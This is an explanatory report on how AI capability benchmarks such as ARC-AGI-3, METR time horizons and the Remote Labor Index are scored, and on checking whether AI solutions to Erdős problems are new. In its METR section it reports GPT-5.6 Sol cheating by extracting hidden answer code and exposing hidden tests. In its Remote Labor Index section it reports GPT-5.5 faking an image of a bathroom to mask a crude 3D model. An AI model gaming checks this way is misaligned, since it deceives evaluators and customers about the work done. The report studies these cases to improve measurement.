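A forum critic, momom2, calls the contrast between human and AI results "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measures to produce it. momom2 objects partly because the human baseline for each level comes only from players who completed it. This does make the baseline stricter than an average person's performance. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system is worse than ordinary people at these games, but a score near 100% is strong evidence that it is at least as good.

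### Scoring a level and a game

The scoring rule, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed on their first try. For a level that the system completes, the score is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and takes the middle one. If there are two in the middle, it takes the one who used more actions. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero.

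If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, its score is (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100 actions, it scores 1%. If it takes 5, the formula gives 400%, but the score is capped at 115%. Squaring the ratio is meant to penalize systems that try everything until something works.

Later levels count for more in a game's score. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes 20 actions instead of the baseline's 10 on the fourth, and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or about 47%. A second limit stops very fast play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. This system completed only the first four levels, so it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, however fast it played. The benchmark score is the average over all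 games.

A system that finishes every level of every game with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, so the score is not the share of games solved. Alberto misreads GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as meaning that the model solves fewer than one game in ten. ARC Prize stops a run once the system has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on the score negligible, because the level would by then be worth at most 4%. But a system stopped on an early level also loses its chance at the later ones, which carry more weight.

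This rule counts only actions in the game, so a system can compute for as long as it likes between moves, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. But the computing for the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

### From 0.5% to saturation in six months

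When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The human baseline at that time was the second-best player, and a level could earn no more than 100%. On 14 April the foundation switched to the median player and raised the maximum to 115%, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* records. Under the new rule Claude Opus 4.6 moved into first place with 0.50%. The main results on the semi-private games since then are these:

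| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

On 28 October the news site EconoTimes was still reporting the two September figures. The software project Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness. The developer is reporting on its own product, and the score would mean much less if it came from the public games than from the hidden ones.

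Astra's play also contradicted ARC Prize's prediction, made before the launch, that AI systems would need far more exploration than people even in games they solved. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now observes that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra recorded positions, rules and planned moves in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played.

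### Which score describes the system

The two harnesses differ in what information the model keeps. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter adds retained reasoning and summaries of long histories, the two features that OpenAI had switched on for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

The argument for using the 62.7% score is that every company's model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. The foundation also has reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. A team at Duke University built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another. The model was relying on a strategy that people had designed, and that strategy didn't work on the other game.

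The argument for accepting the 99.9% score is that memory is part of the system. The human players remembered their reasoning between moves, and OpenAI's customers use the model with these features switched on. Chollet rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are public.

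TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The adapter clearly matters a great deal, but the headline overstates its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's own test and scored only 38.3%, on the easier public games. Good memory made the near-perfect score possible, but only for a much stronger model. Astra's score with the Standard harness isn't a fixed property of the model either, since it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort.

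The higher figure is better for judging whether an AGI exists, because the claim concerns a complete system, and general-purpose memory is a legitimate part of one. Measuring progress or ranking companies requires results from the same harness. On that basis, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% mixes the two harnesses, as TNW admits its launch coverage did.

### How contamination and tuning would show

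A model can have an unfair advantage even if it has never seen the hidden games. Its developer may have trained it on thousands of imitations, which would make it better at this style of game but not at anything else. ARC Prize tries to discount such gains but can't inspect a company's training data. Anthropic, for example, could have trained Claude Opus 5 this way, because it finished the model after the format became public.

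One warning sign is knowledge that the prompt didn't supply, like Gemini's colours. Another is a large gap between scores on public and hidden games. An entrant in this year's competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the hidden score. Astra's results come from the semi-private set, so simple memorising of the public games can't explain them, though training on imitations still could, at least in part.

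The most informative check is a different test of the same skill. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4, in a statistical tie with two other models. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning told The Decoder that this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger reasoning. Both explanations can be true, and the Witness results suggest that the ARC-AGI-3 score overstates how broadly the model improved. The same comparison for Astra would help show whether its 99.9% reflects a general ability to learn or skill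 at one style of game.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, early models may have failed largely because they struggled to see a scene in a grid of numbers. ARC Prize had ruled this out because Opus 4.6 could play some games very well from the same numbers when it used the Duke harness. But that harness let the model write code to process its input, so it may have helped with perception as well as strategy.

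### What a saturated score shows

The paper *ARC-AGI-3* specified in advance that a system beats the benchmark if it matches human efficiency, on average, on private games it has not seen before. Astra did this on the semi-private set, using the Provider Adapter. This is good evidence that an AI system can work out the rules and purpose of an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people do, at least for games of this kind.

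The foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. In the spring, ARC Prize had published its human results with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The two positions are compatible, though they may look like a change of standard. If an AGI must be able to learn whatever people can learn, a system that fails at games people can learn is not AGI. Passing removes that objection but leaves every other human skill untested.

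ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite endings and lack the open-endedness of the real world. They are also short. The designers aimed for games that people could finish in about 20 minutes, and the typical successful player took eight. A system could master all of them and still be unable to learn a job over several months, where the goals shift and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

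## Testing a system on paid work and everyday tasks

Most definitions of AGI require a system to do many kinds of work and to do them reliably. Short games are a poor measure of both. Researchers measure breadth by giving a system tasks from many occupations. Measuring reliability requires running the same task several times to see how often the system succeeds.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI abilities jump suddenly in a few kinds of work or improve gradually across many. They used more than 6,000 tasks based on the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, with over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, and found mostly gradual, broad improvement. They included only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding applies only to desk work.

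One way to test reliability is to check whether a system gets the same question right every time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and tested it on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. It answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, the model would have about a 91% chance of success on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. A model that always got five of every eight questions right and always failed the other three would have the same score. An employer who knew which questions this second model always got right could rely on it for those, but would have to check everything the first model produced.

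### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed a given share of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
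2. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

One way to write such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵏ)

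where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with H = 8 hours and k = 1. It has an even chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a two-hour task, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

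The horizon measures difficulty, so it doesn't show how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also an average, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

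METR's professionals have about five years of experience on average, but they start each task unfamiliar with the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

The measured horizons rose quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks in the suite took people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. To find a 50% point, METR needs tasks long enough that the agent often fails. If the agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimated horizon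 depends on a few results and the assumed shape of the curve.

On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This is the latest figure, but it is rounded and second-hand.

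### How cheating changed one model's horizon

METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In other tasks, it submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and by that rule the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs.

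The strict rule is the best one for judging whether the model did the work. A customer who orders a working program doesn't get what they paid for if the program copies the answers to the tests. But 11.3 hours may understate what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts seems fairer, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

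OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report before publication, because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### From clean tasks to messy ones

Most of METR's older tasks have precise instructions and a result that a program can check, but much paid work has neither. The November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

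OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest that the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most, far below the working week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that charts based on METR's horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

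METR has never claimed that its tasks stand for whole jobs, though Naam is right that many people read the charts that way. METR's follow-up research found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. OpenAI also estimated the human times rather than measuring them, so the two horizons aren't strictly comparable. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

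### Using a computer, and credit for unfinished work

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent can use a computer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

A percentage score on long tasks can mean either the share of tasks the agent finished or the average share of each task it got right. Suppose each of ten tasks has ten steps, and an agent completes nine steps of every task. It scores 90% with partial credit, but 0% if only finished tasks count. Partial credit helps track progress because it shows improvement before an agent can finish any task. Full completion is closer to what an employer needs, since a tax return with one wrong figure is still wrong. Unless we know which kind of score 72.6% is, we can't conclude that Astra finishes nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

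Agents' Last Exam, the set of office tasks on which GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, also has a partial-credit measure. On that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, is stricter, and its main measure gives zero to any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The ratio alone doesn't show how dependable either model is, because 4% is twice 2% just as 80% is twice 40%.

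### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

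An agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. It has risen steeply:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
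| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 second in the November ranking with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. Each of the 240 projects is worth about 0.4 points, so the two differ by a single project. Fable 5.2 completed about 99 projects, almost twice as many as either.

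Better harnesses explain some of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the set-up for the July results. Each agent had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the project reached its spending limit. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose computing cost more.

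Incomplete testing can also affect the rate. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that Fable 5's first published score, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If the model had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest at the time.

The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's passing threshold so that the pass rate for older models matched the human one, then applied that threshold to newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated their success. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was crude. An evaluator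 could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges still do badly.

A time horizon can't summarise these results, because the success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but in July they still couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The time a task takes a person seems to predict how hard it is for AI within software, but not across the wider range of work that a definition of AGI covers.

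Even an automation rate of 100% would leave much of a job untested, because the projects involve no conversations with the client and none lasts for months. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews this index and two similar benchmarks, and concludes that high scores wouldn't show that AI can take over a digital profession from end to end, because the tasks are too well defined and too separate from one another.

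The research institute Epoch AI came closer to testing a job by giving six models some of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two in the title, met the institute's standard for an employee. Epoch AI is only one employer with its own standard, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But it is strong evidence against the claim that the best current models can simply replace a research employee.

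### Everyday errands

OpenAI also built a test of everyday tasks, described in HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Its researchers started from surveys of how people spend their time and asked about 4,000 people what they wanted an AI assistant to do. About 100 users then wrote tasks and rules for marking the answers, and had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 98% on organising volunteers before a flood.

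These results suggest that recent progress extends beyond mathematics and code. However, they come from OpenAI, which sells the model, and the selection favours AI because OpenAI left out activities that AI can't help with. A good plan is also only part of most errands, since someone still has to cook the meals or talk to the volunteers who don't turn up.

### The ten tasks of the Marcus-Brundage bet

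On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they leave the verdict to a panel of judges they both accept. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. The judges may also credit a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it with modest resources. The guideline is about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

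No verdict is due before the deadline. The table gives the closest evidence for each task in November 2026:

| Task | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Not covered by the main work benchmarks |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Not covered by the main work benchmarks |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | No direct result; the Remote Labor Index finds AI relatively good at writing reports |
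| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Partly shown: Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3's small turn-based games, but testing real-time games was still beyond agents in July |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Partly shown by strict legal tests, with OpenAI reporting its own results |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown: agents still fail many freelance programming projects |
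| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not covered by the main work benchmarks |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not covered by the main work benchmarks |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed: the Riemann proof came from a mathematician working with Claude |
| 10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Partly shown: Astra helped to formalise a proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet asks for 20 successes on 20 papers |

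A missing test doesn't mean AI fails the task. An early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put the chance that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030 at 99%. Forecasters there still gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus himself predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. His later count of at most two predates Astra and looks out of date after further progress in games, legal work and formal proofs, but the evidence is still well short of eight tasks.

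Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. The threshold is demanding because a system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four. If the tasks run in order of difficulty, the hardest four are the last in the table, so one of the two could be formalising proofs, but the other would have to be a prize-worthy book, screenplay or scientific discovery. A reader who commented on the bet objected that tasks 7 to 9 verge on superintelligence, since few people could do any of them.

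The objection is sound if someone uses the bet as a minimum standard for AGI. Marcus and Brundage claimed only that success at eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. They also said they drew the tasks from proposals about both AGI and intelligence that matches leading humans. A system that did all eight would have a very strong claim to be AGI, but a system might match an ordinary adult even if it did only seven.

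### Driving, robots and the definitions that leave them out

Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. Several definitions of AGI also exclude physical tasks. Brockman's definition in the spring, as quoted by R&D World, covered almost any intellectual task involving "how you use your computer". In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the author Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Even by this standard, he calls Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI.

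The Google DeepMind scale and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also leave out physical abilities, but OpenAI's charter, the coffee test and Metaculus's checklist do not. A robot's failure in a kitchen therefore counts against AGI under the charter but not under Mollick's definition.

For driving, the most useful data are crash rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers, and the AGI Society lists these comparisons among the established tests of ability outside text. A fair comparison needs human figures from similar roads, because crashes per mile differ between city streets and motorways. A low rate shows that the cars are safe where the company operates them, but not that they could cope with any road in any weather, the standard LeCun had in mind when he asked for a level-5 car. It is also little evidence about Astra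 or Claude, because a specialised system can drive very well without making a language model any more general.

Robots controlled by a language model are more relevant, because the same model also writes code and reports. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots even for tasks it was never explicitly trained on. A company video shows robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. On RoboDojo, a test in which the model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 did better than other leading language models and most systems built specifically for robots.

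These results will weaken the argument that language models can't transfer their abilities to the physical world if independent testers confirm them. But a video of successes doesn't show how often the robot failed, and a simulation leaves out worn parts, slippery objects and people who get in the way. Unscrewing a bottle cap is also only a small part of a household task such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. To do household work, a robot must cope with rooms it has never seen, for hours at a time, without breaking things.

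## Establishing that a problem was unsolved

Someone who credits an AI system with solving an open problem is claiming both that the solution is correct and that nobody had found it before. Software can check a proof line by line, but that check doesn't show whether someone had already proved the same result. The second claim needs its own investigation, and several well-publicised AI solutions turned out not to be new.

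Many of these cases involve questions posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and scattered his questions through papers and letters. The questions are mostly short and concern whole numbers, networks and arrangements of points, areas of mathematics in which language models do comparatively well.

### What "open" means in the Erdős database

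Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the Erdős problems in 2023 because he couldn't keep track of which ones people had solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that he made the list for his own use and put it online for convenience. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where professionals and amateurs began to work on the problems together. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that the database held 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved and 645 unresolved.

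Each problem's page gives its status. Bloom warns there that "open" reflects only his current belief, and that a solution may exist in literature he doesn't know of. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke searched the whole list. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they write that in their experience "open" roughly means that at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

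The wording of a problem can also be wrong. Bloom's page for Problem 75 accurately copied the wording of a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated his own question. A system may give a correct proof for a misstated problem without settling the question that interested mathematicians.

### The ten solutions of October 2025

Sawhney started with Problem 339, a question about sums of distinct numbers. Erdős and a co-author had posed it in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, too many for a person to read in search of one answer. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of Bloom's page, and the model found a published solution on the first query. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he then contacted Sellke, who was on leave from a university post to work for OpenAI. Together they had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem still marked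 open.

Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom said GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems, but that he personally had not known of them. Weil deleted his post.

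Sellke and Weil described the same ten results, but only Sellke's wording was accurate. "Found solutions" can mean finding existing proofs in the literature or working out new ones, and Weil's phrase "previously unsolved" ruled out the first meaning.

Some critics then went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Several of the answers were much harder to find than that suggests:

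- **Problem 515** asks about integrals along a path. The 1984 paper that settles it proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question.
- **Problem 1043** dates from 1958. The answer is a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even a published review of that paper overlooked it. Most of the work is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.
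- **Problem 750** is still only partly answered. GPT-5 found a theorem on a slightly different question and supplied the easy step that connects the two.

GPT-5 also contributed a new idea on Problem 848, and Sawhney and Sellke combined it with suggestions from commenters on Bloom's site to settle the problem. The ten solutions themselves show that GPT-5 could search and read mathematics very well, but they are not evidence that it could solve unsolved problems.

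### How to look for an earlier solution

Problem databases are a good place to start, and it helps to check more than one. For example, *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, a separate site, gives the history, progress and references for his questions about networks. But contributors to a database can only record what they have noticed.

The next step is to search the literature by meaning, because keywords often fail. Bloom's problem numbers don't help in finding older work, since they date only from 2024. Titles may not help either. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on Problem 490 before he found that a paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős" had already solved it. Language models are well suited to this kind of search. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls ChatGPT "fantastic" at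 finding references and connections that Google Scholar can't.

The search for earlier solutions should cover other languages, neighbouring fields and even papers older than the question. A 1947 example by the mathematician Marshall Hall answered Problem 707 decades before Erdős posed it.

A search that finds nothing is also worth recording. After the October episode, Bloom, Terence Tao of UCLA and others began posting failed literature searches on the problem pages. Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely. Repeating a search with the same model adds less evidence than using a different model or asking a person who knows the field, because the same model may miss the same paper again.

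Specialists may also know of results that a search can't find. Carl Darby, for instance, solved Problem 591 but never published his proof. Specialists can also recognise when an answer follows immediately from a theorem that nobody had connected with the problem. The investigation should include privately circulated work, although disputes over simultaneous work are mainly about credit.

Announcing a result publicly also tests whether it is new, but the correction can be embarrassing. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had proved a theorem that settles the problem. Barreto admitted the mistake, writing that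 he had "fallen for this twice now" and found it "quite gut-wrenching", and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

### What Google DeepMind found, and what it nearly missed

The user who corrected Barreto belonged to a Google DeepMind team that already knew about the 1977 paper. From 2 to 9 December the team had run Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on the 700 problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that the agent gave correct answers to the intended question for 13 of them:

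| What the agent had done | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found a solution that was already in the literature | 5 |
| Derived a solution that people later found in the literature | 4 |
| Produced the first known solution to part of a problem | 2 |
| Produced the first known solution to a whole problem | 2 |

Nine of the 13 answers therefore already existed. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, not four. The number fell as they searched further, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and once more after publication. Every reduction came from finding earlier work, not from a mathematical error. An earlier version of the study counted five new solutions and eight old ones, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives those figures. Anyone citing a count of new results should therefore check for a later correction.

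Feng and colleagues spent the most time looking for earlier solutions and working out what each question meant, though they had expected verification to be the hard part. They call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". They find it plausible that people discovered the four remaining solutions years ago but did not think them worth publishing.

### What the system could have read

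In the four rediscoveries, the system might have worked out the known result independently or reproduced something from its training data without identifying the source. Feng and colleagues call the second possibility "subconscious plagiarism". The model may have absorbed the main idea from a textbook or a later paper without copying any passage word for word.

Their clearest example is Problem 1089, about the number of different distances between points. A remark in a 1981 paper answers it, though its authors apparently didn't realise that Erdős had asked the question. That paper doesn't appear in Aletheia's log, so the team classified the answer as an independent rediscovery. But the paper's sequel appears in the log many times, and the team thinks unnoticed borrowing is very likely.

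Something similar happened when Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a coding theory problem that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, the model produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon of Princeton University had published the full result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the first half. When they asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new session, its response named Alon's paper. A judge can do the same by asking about the problem in a fresh session without requesting a proof.

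A judge needs the full log, including web searches and the files the system opened, to check whether it read a solution while working. Even if the log contains no solution, the model may have seen one in training. The usual evidence against this is the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Epoch AI (2026) applies this check to FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 problems that were open when the institute created it in August 2026. People or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. The latest published cutoff of any model tested was June 2026, earlier than any of those solutions.

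That makes it very unlikely that a model learned one of the 17 new solutions in training. It doesn't rule out a forgotten solution from 1961, which would predate every model's cutoff. A model with internet access could also read a solution posted after its cutoff, so both the dates and the log need checking.

### Hard problems and neglected ones

A problem may have gone unsolved because hardly anyone had tried it, so the lack of a solution doesn't show that no human could have found one. This matters because the boldest claims about AI rest on problems that people tried and failed to solve.

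Most of the early successes were on neglected problems. Feng and colleagues write that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty", and judge that the right expert could easily have dealt with almost all of them. Barreto and Price got a new result in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728, which is about divisibility. Tao wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the result was not in the existing literature, although similar results with similar proofs were. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor. Solving it gave little reason to think that the model could do what mathematicians could not.

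Four signs help to show whether people had made a serious effort:

- **Age.** An old problem has had more time to attract attention, but age alone is weak evidence. Problem 1043 had an answer within three years and still spent time on a list of open problems more than 60 years later.
- **Prizes.** Erdős offered token sums of $10 or $25 for some problems and thousands of dollars for those he thought important or difficult. A large prize therefore records an expert's opinion from before anyone knew the answer. Many good problems have no prize, so its absence means little.
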